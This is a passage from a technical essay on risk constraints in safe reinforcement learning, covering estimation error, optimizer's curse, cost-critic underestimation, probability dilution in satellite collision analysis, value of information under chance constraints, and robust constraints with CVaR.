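The robot could estimate p by counting injuries on Route B. If it makes 100 deliveries, it has a 37% chance of seeing no injuries and wrongly concluding that the route meets the CVaR limit. After 400 deliveries, the chance of this error rises to 43%, because a record with up to three injuries now passes. After 4,000 deliveries, the chance falls to about 6%, but by then the robot will have injured around 40 people.

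Estimating a probability p by counting over N episodes gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For small p, the relative error is about 1/√(pN). Reducing it to 10% takes about 10,000 episodes if p is 0.01 and a million if p is 0.0001. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* proves similar rates for other estimates, under some assumptions about the cost distribution. For CVaR, the relative error shrinks as 1/√(αN) if costs are common enough to fill the tail. For a limit based on the mean and variance, it shrinks as 1/√(fN), where f is the share of episodes with any cost. Such a limit needs far fewer episodes for a robot that drains its battery a little in every episode, but not on Route B, where f is only 0.01.

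A designer may need only an upper bound on p, not an accurate estimate. If n independent episodes pass without a violation, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Supporting a tolerance of 0.05 takes 59 episodes without a violation. Supporting 0.0001 takes about 30,000, or about four years at 20 deliveries a day, and a single violation raises that requirement to about 47,000. The policy must be much safer than the tolerance to have a good chance of passing. If its true violation probability were 0.00005, half the tolerance, it would complete 30,000 episodes without a violation only 22% of the time. The results apply only to the policy that produced them, and a learning agent changes its policy with every update.

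Policies close to the limit need the most data. Distinguishing a violation probability of 4% from one of 5% by two standard errors takes about 1,900 episodes, and distinguishing 4.9% from 5% takes about 190,000. Lu and Yi prove a comparable result for agents that learn the transition probabilities of a small, finite problem. To certify safety, the number of samples for each pair of state and action has to grow as

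1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²)

where γ is the discount factor and ρ is the margin between the tolerance and the violation probability of the policy used for comparison. Halving the margin quadruples the data. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

Mean and CVaR limits also depend on the severity of events that the agent may never have sampled. Suppose Route B also has a one in 10,000 chance of an accident that costs 100,000. The robot would have only about a 10% chance of seeing such an accident in 1,000 deliveries. The accident raises the route's mean cost from 1 to 11 and its CVaR from 20 to 220, but it raises P(*C* > 5) only from 0.01 to 0.0101.

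A clean record puts an upper bound on the probability of such an accident but not on its cost. If the designer knows that no episode can cost more than M, then n clean episodes support an upper bound on CVaR of 3M/(nα). Showing that CVaR is within a limit of 15 at α = 0.05 therefore takes 400 clean episodes if M is 100 and 40,000 if M is 10,000. Without a known maximum, no number of clean episodes can show that the limit is met.

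All these figures assume that conditions stay the same. If p is 0.005 in summer and 0.01 on icy winter streets, a robot with only summer data will estimate a CVaR of about 10 when the true value in winter is 20. Data from more summer deliveries would narrow the confidence interval around 10 without correcting the error for winter.

### Why a search favours underestimated risks

A learning agent compares many policies and keeps the most rewarding one that appears to meet its limit. Suppose the limit allows violations in 5% of episodes, and the agent tests each candidate policy on a separate set of 200 episodes. A candidate passes if it has at most ten violations. The table shows how often unsafe candidates pass by luck.

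| True violation probability | One candidate passes | At least one of 20 passes | At least one of 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 34% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 8% | 7% | 76% | over 99% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 15% | 56% |

Each test is unbiased, since a policy with a true rate of 6% has an average measured rate of 6%. The bias arises because the agent keeps only the policies that passed. Their measured rates average 4.2%, but if the agent tested them again on new episodes, the average would return to 6% and two in three would fail. Including some safe candidates doesn't solve the problem if the risky ones earn more, because the agent prefers a risky policy that passed by chance to a safe one with a lower reward.

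This is an instance of the optimizer's curse. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the bias persists even if the estimates are right on average, because it comes from the selection. According to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the bias becomes much worse when the search covers complex policies that respond to many details of each case. More data makes the errors smaller, but *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that the probability of being too optimistic does not fall to zero as the sample grows.

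Finance researchers met this problem early because they choose portfolios by minimizing a CVaR that they estimate from past returns. *The instability of downside risk measures* (2008) reports that sampling error makes these portfolios unstable. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) cites a study by Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn that found the portfolios fragile even when the data come from an ideal normal distribution.

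In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Kim and Jang (2026) chose treatment strategies for simulated sepsis patients, with a limit on the number of treatments. One rule required only that the estimated mean number of treatments be within the limit. With more candidates, this rule more often chose a strategy whose true mean was over the limit: 4.6% of the time with seven and 8.0% with 21.

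They also give an upper bound on the error. If an agent tests each of G candidates on n independent episodes, then with probability at least 1 − η, every candidate that passes has a true violation probability of at most

tolerance + √(ln(2G/η) / (2n))

With 20 candidates, 200 episodes per candidate and η = 0.05, the added term is 0.13, so with a tolerance of 5%, the true probability is guaranteed only to be at most 18%. With a million candidates, the term would be only 0.21. Reducing it to 0.01 for 20 candidates takes about 33,000 episodes per candidate. In their simulations, the observed errors were about a third smaller than this term. The bound covers only a fixed, finite list of candidates, whereas a neural network can represent infinitely many policies.

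### Cost critics that predict too little

Most agents rely on a critic's prediction of future cost instead of testing every policy separately, and the same bias can arise inside the critic. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 5, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The lower of the two estimates is 4 three times out of four, so an agent that picks the action with the lower estimate will choose one whose estimated cost averages 4.5. If the critic then uses this estimate to learn the cost of the previous state, it will underestimate that cost too. With the same error at every step and a discount factor of 0.9, the total underestimate would approach 4.5.

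Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested for this bias in CPO and in a Lagrangian method that adjusts its multiplier with a technique from industrial control. They compared the critics' predictions with the average cost of 1,000 episodes run under the same policy. In several environments, both algorithms consistently underestimated the cost during training. Selection is a plausible explanation, since both algorithms lower the predicted cost when the policy is over budget, but the comparison shows only that the underestimate exists. Gao and colleagues argue that the underestimate makes dangerous states look safe, which draws the agent towards those that offer a high reward.

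Learning from old data can have a similar effect. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) notes that critics may underestimate cost when they learn from episodes that a different policy produced. The paper explains that these errors are more serious for cost than for reward because a reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly, while the agent compares a cost critic's prediction with a fixed budget. A critic that predicts half of every true cost ranks the actions perfectly, but it makes a policy with a true cost of 40 appear to meet a budget of 25.

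For this reason, a high correlation between predicted and actual costs doesn't show whether the predictions are accurate enough to compare with a budget. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between a critic's mean predictions and the safety costs a four-legged robot later incurred. This is good evidence that the critic can tell more dangerous situations from less dangerous ones, which is what the method needs to decide where the robot should practise.

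Hou and colleagues tested whether disagreement among their critics works as a warning. They removed the data for one region of the environment, retrained the critics and measured how well their disagreement identified the missing region, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification. In two comparisons, the area was 0.17 and 0.10 higher than for critics that had lost an equal amount of other data. Disagreement therefore responds to gaps in experience, but because the critics all learn from the same targets, they can agree on a wrong estimate.

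### Assuming the wrong shape

A critic can also predict the mean correctly and get the tail wrong. Some algorithms, such as Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), predict the mean and variance of the cost and calculate CVaR as if the distribution were normal. Route B has a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of about 9.95. Even if the critic knew both exactly, the normal approximation would give these results:

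| | True value | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| P(*C* > 5) | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| P(*C* > 50) | 0.01 | 0.0000004 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 20 | 21.5 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 100 | 27.5 |

The approximation can make a route look much too dangerous or much too safe, depending on the threshold. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is nearly right only by coincidence. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* calculates that for an agent trained on a navigation task, a normal distribution would also have understated the probability of exceeding the budget, by a factor of about 30,000, which is a less extreme error than the one on the battery task.

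Quantile critics don't assume a particular shape for the distribution, but they can miss events rarer than their highest quantile. Hou and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two approaches, with CVaR measured as the highest average cost per step in 20 test episodes, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Normal: return | Normal: CVaR | Quantile: return | Quantile: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
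| Goal1 | 0.0 | 0.006 | 10.0 | 0.349 |
| Button1 | −4.8 | 1.384 | 18.6 | 0.416 |
| Push1 | −2.3 | 1.078 | 0.3 | 0.282 |
| Hopper | 3,129 | 0.016 | 533 | 0.011 |
| Ant | −195 | 4.443 | 797 | 0.123 |

The quantile method had the lower CVaR on four of the five tasks. On Goal1, the normal method had almost no cost but earned no reward. On Hopper, the normal method earned nearly six times as much reward with a slightly higher CVaR. The two methods use different learning algorithms, and the researchers had to reproduce WCSAC, so the gap does not measure the effect of the critic alone. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, WCSAC did much better, keeping its mean cost well below the budget of 25 on two running tasks. On Ant, its cost was 10.6, compared with 3.6 for the paper's own quantile method. Both had zero cost on HalfCheetah.

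Prediction errors can raise the true CVaR more when a designer limits only the predicted mean, relying on the fact that CVaR is at most the mean divided by α, than when the designer limits predicted CVaR. With a root-mean-square error of 2 in the quantiles and α = 0.05, the same paper's bounds allow the error to add as much as 40 to the true CVaR under the limit on the mean, compared with about 9 under the limit on predicted CVaR.

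### Predicted and realized risk

In theory, a CVaR limit at α = 0.02 guarantees that no more than 2% of episodes exceed the budget. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports how often episodes exceeded the budget under two algorithms that limit CVaR. One adjusts a multiplier, and the other combines CPO's small updates with a critic that predicts the cost distribution. Its figures are averages over the second half of training in 30 runs.

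| Task | No constraint | CVaR with a multiplier | CVaR with CPO's updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on a limited battery | 69.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Navigation | 51.2% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Crossing an icy lake | 30.8% | 35.4% | 2.0% |

The guarantee applies to the policy's true CVaR, while the algorithms work with an estimate. Estimation error may not explain all the excess, since a multiplier that adjusts too slowly also leaves a policy over its limit. On the icy lake, the first algorithm exceeded the budget more often than an agent with no constraint, which suggests that its training failed more generally.

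Kim and Jang isolated the effect of estimation error by calculating the true costs through simulation and then adding errors of a known size. In the sepsis simulation, they compared the rule that limits the estimated mean with one that allows at most a 20% chance of exceeding the budget. With random errors of 15%, the strategies selected under the mean rule had a true mean over budget in up to 18.7% of cases. Those selected under the chance rule never did, but their success rates were 9 to 27 percentage points below those of the best strategy whose true mean was within budget. The shortfall under the mean rule was 1.4 to 3.5 points.

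A consistent underestimate does not cancel out the way random errors partly do. Kim and Jang point out that a model trained on past cases can easily underestimate costs, because people in worse condition usually receive more treatment. When they lowered all the cost estimates by 10%, the chance rule still never chose a strategy whose true mean was over budget. The rate of such choices was 0.7% when costs were underestimated by 30%, 9.2% at 40% and 33.1% at 50%. The overall size of the bias does not reliably predict whether the rule will exceed the budget. One model that they trained on data had a smaller average bias and still led the rule to do so.

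These figures make the chance rule look more robust than it is. They count a failure only when the true mean exceeds the budget, but the rule is supposed to limit the probability of exceeding the budget. A strategy can break the 20% tolerance while its mean is still well under budget. Measured by that probability, the rule kept to its tolerance on average in every setting, but at some tolerances nearly half of the individual choices exceeded the tolerance, usually by less than the error bound allowed.

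Underestimating the spread of costs has a different effect. Kim and Jang halved the estimated spread for each strategy without changing its mean. The mean rule was unaffected because it ignores spread. The chance rule admitted strategies it had previously excluded, and the true probability of exceeding the budget rose to between 15% and 21% in three simulated settings. Outcomes improved by more than five percentage points, so a designer who looked only at mean cost and outcomes would think the system had improved.

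A CVaR limit left a larger margin for errors in estimated probabilities. With a nominal tolerance of 20% and the same budget, strategies that met the chance constraint exceeded the budget 6% to 12% of the time, while those that met the CVaR limit exceeded it 1% to 3% of the time. CVaR is more sensitive to an error in a rare probability, but with the same budget and tail level it is also the stricter limit, so it may take a larger error to make the agent exceed the budget too often.

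## How the verdict changes when the agent knows more or less

An agent that reasons correctly from its data can still reach a different verdict when the data get better or worse. Its probabilities depend on what it knows, and its knowledge can change while the danger stays the same. Satellite operators regularly face this problem because they apply a limit on collision probability while knowing the objects' positions only roughly.

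### Poor tracking and low probabilities

Before two satellites pass close to each other, the operator estimates their separation at the closest point and the possible error in that estimate. The encounter is so brief that both satellites move in almost straight lines, which reduces the problem to a plane at right angles to their relative motion. The satellites collide if their true separation in this plane is less than *R*, their combined radius, so the probability of a collision is the share of the possible separations that lies inside a circle of radius *R*. According to *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019), operators typically move a satellite if this probability is at least 1 in 10,000. In effect, they apply a chance constraint with a tolerance of 0.0001.

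Suppose the estimated miss distance is zero, so the best guess is a direct hit, and the error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each direction. The probability of a collision is then

1 − exp(−*R*² / 2σ²)

The table gives the results for a combined radius of 10 m, along with those for an estimated miss of 200 m.

| σ | Estimated miss of 0 | Estimated miss of 200 m |
|---|---|---|
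| 10 m | 39% | practically 0 |
| 50 m | 2% | 0.0007% |
| 100 m | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 1 km | 0.005% | 0.005% |

When σ is 1 km, the probability of a collision is below the 0.01% limit even though the best estimate is a direct hit. No other estimate of the miss distance would give a higher probability. Even a predicted direct hit falls below the limit once σ exceeds about 707 m, so beyond that point no tracking result could lead the operator to move the satellite.

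This effect is called probability dilution. When the estimated miss is 200 m, a low probability can mean either that the operator knows the satellites will miss or that the operator hardly knows where they are. According to Hejduk and colleagues, in the week before an encounter the probability typically starts low because the positions are uncertain, rises as new tracking data arrive, and then falls sharply once the data are good enough to show a miss. In the rare case of a real collision course, it would keep rising towards 1.

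Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* that dilution comes from treating ignorance as physical variation. If the satellites' thrusters fired at random and scattered them over a kilometre, a collision really would become less likely. Poor tracking scatters only the estimates of their positions and doesn't change their courses.

### The false confidence theorem

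Balch and colleagues show that dilution is a special case of a more general result. The theorem concerns methods that spread probability smoothly over the possible values of an unknown quantity, so that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1. Choose any ε and q between 0 and 1. Whatever the true value is, there is some false claim A for which

Pr(the method gives A a probability of at least 1 − ε) ≥ q

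where Pr refers to repeated sets of data. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.99, for example, the method is at least 99% sure of something false at least 99% of the time.

To prove this, we can draw a circle around the true value, small enough that the method will almost always put less than 1% of its probability inside it. The claim that the true value lies outside the circle is false, but it receives more than 99% of the probability.

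The proof uses the true value to choose the false claim, so a method that is confident of that claim may still be right about everything that matters, and the result is not alarming by itself. But operators care about the small circle in which the satellites collide, and its size does not depend on the proof. If σ is ten times the combined radius, the calculated probability of a miss is at least 99.5% whatever the data, even when the satellites are heading straight for each other.

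Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reply that a different statistical method avoids the problem. They use a simplified, two-dimensional version of the satellite problem from Martin's *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016). In their simulation, satellites collide if they come within 2.00 units of each other, and the true distance is 1.99. They generated 100,000 sets of measurements at each noise level. The Bayesian calculation gave higher probabilities of a miss as the noise increased.

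Their alternative is a confidence distribution, which defines the confidence in a collision as how often two satellites that were only just touching would appear at least as far apart as the measurements show. In the simulation, this method gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only about 5% of the data sets. In one example with a measured distance of 5 and σ = 2.5, the confidence in a collision was 22%, compared with a Bayesian probability of about 5%. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) agrees that this calibration prevents dilution, but argues that dilution and false confidence are separate problems.

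With a tracking error of 1 km and a combined radius of 10 m, the confidence in a collision is above 5% whenever the measured miss distance is less than about 2.4 km. An operator who moved the satellite in all those cases would fail to act on at most 5% of collision courses, but nearly all of the manoeuvres would be unnecessary.

### Is the low probability wrong?

A Bayesian can defend the original calculation. Space is large and satellites are small, so two satellites whose positions are barely known probably won't collide. Hejduk and colleagues compare them to two cars parked somewhere in a large car park, which are unlikely to be next to each other. If the assumptions about where satellites tend to be are correct, the average probability of a collision over all encounters is the same with good or poor tracking, and better data only show which encounters are dangerous.

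If those assumptions hold, about 50 in a million encounters with an estimated miss of zero and an error of 1 km will end in a collision, as the probability of 0.005% implies. But an operator who acts only above 0.01% does nothing about any of these encounters, so all 50 collisions occur. The Bayesian calculation gives the share of such encounters that end in a collision, while Balch and colleagues are concerned with the share of collisions that the operator fails to prevent. Both figures are correct, and the second is a serious problem if the operator takes a low probability as proof of safety.

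When a low collision probability is based on poor data, NASA's Hejduk and colleagues give the verdict "no conclusion" rather than treating it as proof of safety. They still recommend leaving the satellite where it is, as they would for any other low probability. By default, they require evidence of danger before a manoeuvre, because thrusters can stick and the mission loses scientific data until the satellite is back in its orbit.

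They also tested two more cautious rules on past encounters of twelve NASA spacecraft. One rule reduces the assumed error until the probability reaches its maximum, then compares that maximum with the limit. For an estimated miss of 200 m and a radius of 10 m, the maximum would be about 0.09%, which is over the limit. The other rule, a simplified form of a proposal by Balch, requires the satellite to move if a region expected to contain the true separation 95% of the time touches the collision circle. Two days before the closest approach, about when operators have to decide, the ordinary rule required 48 manoeuvres among the poorly tracked encounters, the maximum-probability rule 95, and the overlap rule 364.

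They add that about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a mission is too small to track, and operators launch satellites anyway. This is a weaker reason for their recommendation than the extra manoeuvres, since operators can avoid only the debris they can track. The extra manoeuvres do not make the satellites safe, though, and they give operators who want to save fuel while keeping to the 1 in 10,000 limit an awkward incentive to sometimes prefer poor tracking to good tracking.

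### A free test that the agent would pay to avoid

Better data can create the same incentive in a simpler case. Suppose an act is worth 10 and has a 4% chance of injuring someone, and the limit caps the risk at 5%. The agent may act, so the agent's expected value is 10. It can also run a free test first. The test shows a risk of 20% in a fifth of cases and zero in the rest, so the average risk is still 4%.

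If the limit applies after each result, the agent is not allowed to act when the risk is 20%. Its expected value falls to 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it would give up as much as 2 in expected value to avoid the test, even though the test would prevent every injury. The test has negative value only because the agent's objective gives no weight to injuries within the limit.

Ordinary decision theory rules this out. Blackwell's theorem (1953) implies that more informative data never lower the expected utility of an agent that chooses the best action, because the agent can always ignore the data. The theorem assumes that the same actions are available whatever the agent learns. Sulganik and Zilcha (1996), in *The Value of Information*, drop this assumption and show that more information can then be a disadvantage. In one of their examples, a manager learns something about the firm's prospects and, under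 insider trading rules, can no longer trade its shares. They prove that better information is always worth having if it never removes an action that would have been available with the poorer information. The example with the test does not meet this condition, because a bad result removes an action.

The effect of information also depends on how value varies with the estimated risk. Information spreads the agent's estimate around its average, in this case from 4% to either 0 or 20%. This cannot reduce the average value if the curve of value against estimated risk is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Under the limit, value is 10 up to a risk of 5% and 0 beyond it, so the curve is not convex. At 4% the value is 10, but the line between the points at 0 and 20% is at 8, which is the average value with the information. *Designing Experiments for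 External Decision Makers* (2026) proves a general version of this result for decision rules that don't choose the best action at every belief. More informative data can move beliefs towards those at which such a rule does badly.

The test can also help. If it showed a risk of 30% instead of 20% in a fifth of cases, the average risk would be 6% and the agent could not act without testing. The test would then raise the agent's expected value from 0 to 8. An agent therefore has a reason to avoid information when its average risk is just below the limit, and to seek it when that risk is just above.

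The loss would disappear if the agent were allowed to ignore the result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) identifies this option as the condition under which free information is never bad for an agent who has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. But here, ignoring the result would mean going ahead with a known 20% risk of injury, which the limit is supposed to prevent.

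### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers argued about this problem for more than a decade. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example with a chance constraint in which sample information had negative value and perfect information had even lower value.

A variation on the test produces the same ordering. Suppose the act is certain to injure someone in 4% of cases and is safe in the rest. A partial test identifies a quarter of the dangerous cases. The agent then refuses to act in 1% of cases, and the risk in the others is about 3%, which the limit allows. The expected value is 9.9. With a perfect test, the agent refuses to act in all the dangerous cases, 4% of the total, and the expected value falls to 9.6.

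| | Expected value | Value of the information | Injuries per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | – | 4 |
| Partial test | 9.9 | −0.1 | 3 |
| Perfect test | 9.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

*A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Charnes and Cooper, 1975) criticized Blau for drawing broad contrasts between Bayesian and classical statistics without developing them in detail. *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (Jagannathan, 1985) used a Bayesian approach to derive the value of sample information, including in chance-constrained models. It introduced a utility function under which the value of information behaved normally. *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (LaValle, 1987) objected that the problem with the utility function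 is not equivalent to the original, so this result does not refute Blau's example.

The act worth 10 shows why LaValle is right. Replace the 5% limit with a charge of 200 for each injury. The agent then acts only if 10 − 200p is at least zero, where p is the risk, and so only if p is at most 5%. Its choices are the same as under the limit for every estimate of the risk. But it values the free test quite differently:

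| | Without the test | With the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5% | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Charge of 200 per injury | 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 2 | 8 | +6 |

The two agents make the same decision about whether to act, but only one of them would give up something to avoid the test. The difference of 8 is the expected charge for the 4% risk. An agent with only a limit assigns no charge to that risk.

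In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), Nau used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) had already called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". That criticism is too strong if applied to limits in general, because a designer can combine a limit with a charge for each injury. In the example, the test lowers value by 2 units and prevents 0.04 injuries on average, so any charge above 50 per injury makes the agent prefer the test, even with the 5% limit in force.

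### Limiting the overall rate instead

A designer could also apply the limit to the overall rate of injury, as calculated before the test. The agent may then test and act in every case, including those with a risk of 20%, because the overall rate is still 4%. Information can no longer make the agent worse off, because the agent can ignore the result. But this limit also lets a well-informed agent use its tolerance in troubling ways.

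Suppose the act is certain to injure someone in 10% of cases and is safe in the rest, and the tolerance is again 5%. Without information, the agent can act in only half of the cases, chosen at random. With perfect information, it can act in every safe case and still use its whole tolerance on cases where it knows someone will be hurt.

| | Expected value | Injuries per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 5 | 5 |
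| Perfect information, limit on the overall rate | 9.5 | 5 |
| Perfect information, limit on each case | 9 | 0 |

The uninformed agent in the first row exposes each person to a 5% risk, counting the lottery. The informed agent in the second row picks out five people in a hundred and knowingly injures them, gaining 10 units of reward each time. If some dangerous acts are worth more than others, it will choose those. Both agents cause the same number of injuries, so someone who cares only about totals will find nothing wrong with the second row. But a tolerance that seemed to allow for bad luck now permits the agent to injure identified people in up to a fraction δ of cases.

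Limits on expected cost have the same problem, as with the robot that drew lots. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example of what it calls "stochastic self-destruction". The agent's expected cost, calculated at the start, must be at most 5. In half of its runs, the agent reaches a point where it has incurred no cost and can choose an action that would meet the limit, but it knowingly chooses one with an expected cost of 8 because that action earns more reward.

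*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) requires the policy to satisfy the limit afresh after every sequence of events it could lead to. This rules out the action with a cost of 8, but makes the problem harder to solve, because the best policy may have to depend on everything that has happened so far. Writing out such a policy takes space that grows exponentially with the length of the run. The paper's algorithm avoids writing out the whole policy by working out each choice only when the agent needs it.

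Renewing the limit after every observation protects people whom the agent knows to be in danger, but it brings back the incentive not to look. One remedy is to charge the agent for each injury. Another is to make the agent run any test that is easy enough, or to judge it by the risk that such a test would have revealed. Either of these testing rules is close to the ordinary idea that drivers must look before reversing, and that drivers who didn't look can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't see a child.

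### The perfect predictor again

Rowe's perfect predictor, who can tell that the ball that fires the gun will not come out, is the limiting case of an agent that keeps learning. As an agent's model of a deterministic process improves, the probability the agent assigns to each injury moves to 0 or 1. Suppose 100 people will each pass a robot once, and earlier causes already determine that four of them will be injured. Each injury has severity 1, and the exposure cost is the probability of injury.

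| Robot's model | Probabilities | Total exposure cost | Part for people who stay unhurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4% for all 100 | 4 | 3.84 |
| Better | 20% for 20 people, 0 for the rest | 4 | 3.2 |
| Perfect | 100% for 4 people, 0 for the rest | 4 | 0 |

The total stays at 4, as it must if the probabilities are correct, but with better models less of it falls on people who stay unhurt. Someone with a risk of p escapes injury with probability 1 − p, so they add an expected p(1 − p) to the part of the total that falls on unhurt people. On average, more informative data can only lower this amount or leave it unchanged. It can fall to zero in a deterministic process, in which case pure risk disappears, but it stops at some positive value if the process involves real chance, as radioactive decay may.

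This is awkward for anyone who defines risk-harm by the agent's own probabilities. On that definition, the robot with the coarse model harms 96 people who never notice anything. If its owner buys a perfect sensor and the robot drives exactly as before, it harms none of them, although only the robot's information about them has changed. Two robots that drive the same way past the same people would also do different amounts of harm if one had a better model. Poor data can also make the harm to the people in real danger look smaller, as it does for satellites on a collision course.

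The agent's own probabilities are better for judging its conduct. A robot that estimates a 4% chance of hitting each person and one that knows which four people it will hit may cause the same injuries, but the second robot's owner is much more to blame. This fits the view that imposing a risk can wrong someone without harming her.

### Public standards and ideal reasoners

The fifth test for a formal model was whose probabilities it uses. A designer who wants harm not to depend on the agent's knowledge could let a public authority set the probabilities. A regulator might assign a 4% risk to everyone who passes a delivery robot on a certain kind of street. The exposure cost is then the same for every robot on that kind of street, and an owner can't lower it by adding or removing sensors.

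Public risk figures also have drawbacks. Somebody has to decide which streets belong together, which is the reference-class problem again. The regulator will also revise the figures when better sensors become common, and the harm that passers-by are said to suffer will change that day. That is acceptable for a fee or a compensation scheme, but it would be strange for an injury to someone's interests to change this way. A fixed figure is also a bad guide to action once the robot knows more. A robot that can see it is about to hit someone should not go ahead, even if her official risk is 4%, so it still needs a limit based on its own information.

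If the probabilities are those of Stefánsson's ideal reasoner, a new sensor only improves the robot's estimate of the harm. It doesn't change how large the harm is or whether the 96 people were harmed.

| Whose probabilities | Does the harm change when the agent learns more? | Can the agent calculate it? | Pure risk in a deterministic world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | yes | yes | exists until its predictions are perfect |
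| A public standard | only if the standard changes | yes, from the published figures | exists as long as the figures are above zero |
| An ideal reasoner's | no | only by estimating it | none, if perfect prediction is possible |

An agent that wants to limit the ideal reasoner's probabilities has to work with its own estimates. This makes no difference to a limit on expected cost if the estimates are correct on average. A well-founded estimate of 4% is also the agent's best estimate of the ideal probability, whether that probability is 4% for everyone or 100% for four people in a hundred. But it matters a great deal for limits on each person's risk, and for any record of who has suffered a risk-harm. Under a 5% limit on the risk to each person, the robot can pass everyone if the ideal probability is 4% for all of them, but must not pass four of them if theirs is 100%. With the coarse model,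 the robot cannot tell which situation it is in.

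## Methods that allow for wrong probabilities

A robot that cannot tell which of several models is right can require its limit to hold under all of them. This is a robust constraint:

max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[*C*] ≤ *d*

Here 𝒫 is a set of transition models around the estimate, and E_P is the expected value if model P is true. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) defines the constrained cost this way, and a designer can replace the mean with CVaR or the probability of a violation. If the data on Route B are consistent with any injury probability between 0.005 and 0.02, the robot must judge the route as if the probability were 0.02. The route then fails the earlier limits on mean cost and CVaR but still passes the chance constraint.

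Poor tracking could make a satellite operator's calculated risk look small. Under a robust constraint, poor data instead enlarge the set of plausible models and make the agent more cautious, but it can become too cautious to do anything. The robot that passes 100 people knows only that about four of them will be injured, so for each person there is a plausible model in which she is certain to be one of the four. A robust 5% limit on each person's risk would therefore stop the robot from passing anybody.

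### Which errors to allow for

Most robust methods let the error in each state and action vary independently, a property called rectangularity. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) explains that the worst model can then be different at every time step. This makes the worst case easy to calculate one step at a time, but that worst case can combine errors that could never occur together. Suppose a robot has ten junctions to cross and knows that exactly one is icy. It slips with probability 0.03 at the icy junction and 0.01 at each of the others, so it can expect 0.12 slips wherever the ice is. A rectangular set of models allows all ten junctions to be icy at once, which gives a worst case of 0.30 expected slips.

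The solution in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) holds for every model in the set. The paper also mentions a less restrictive alternative, which treats the model's parameters as random and uses a chance constraint.

Lagrangian methods are less reliable for robust constraints. In an ordinary CMDP, the best permitted policy and the Lagrangian problem have the same value under mild conditions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this equality can fail when the constraint is robust. In the paper's example, an agent earns reward for staying in one state but must also visit another often enough, without knowing how often its attempts to move will succeed. The worst case for reward is that they often succeed, and the worst case for visits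 is that they rarely do, so the agent has to prepare for two incompatible models at once.

Their numerical example requires more visits than any policy can make. If it instead required half the achievable maximum, their formulas would give a best return of 1.70, while the Lagrangian problem would have a value of 1.73. The agent could close this gap, which is small in this example, by choosing at random at the start between always trying to move and never trying, but not by randomizing again at each step.

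Ma and colleagues therefore use no multiplier. Their algorithm lowers the worst-case cost whenever it exceeds the limit and otherwise increases reward. They tested it on a small grid with a short path past obstacles and a longer, safer one. The robot's moves always succeeded during training, but it could slip during testing. The robust algorithm learned the longer path, and a similar algorithm without robustness learned the shorter one. Their proof allows the final policy to exceed the limit by an amount that grows with the size of the set, so the guarantee is weakest when the agent is most uncertain. An earlier version of the paper omitted this term by mistake.

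### CVaR as a robust limit

A CVaR limit already gives some protection of this kind. CVaR equals the highest expected cost that anyone could produce by reweighting the outcomes:

CVaR_α(*C*) = max over w of E[w*C*], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

The weight w multiplies the probability of each outcome, and the second condition keeps the total probability at 1. At α = 0.05 the largest weight is 20. On Route B, the worst reweighting raises the probability of an injury from 0.01 to 0.20, which gives an expected cost of 0.20 × 100 = 20, the route's CVaR. On Route A, it raises the probability of an injury from 0.10 to the maximum of 1, which gives an expected cost of 10.

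If CVaR is within budget, the mean cost is too, even if every costly outcome is up to 20 times as likely as the robot estimates. A one-in-a-million accident can count as twenty in a million, but an accident with an estimated probability of zero still counts as zero. So if a robot estimates probabilities by counting how often each outcome has occurred, CVaR does not protect against kinds of accident the robot has never seen.

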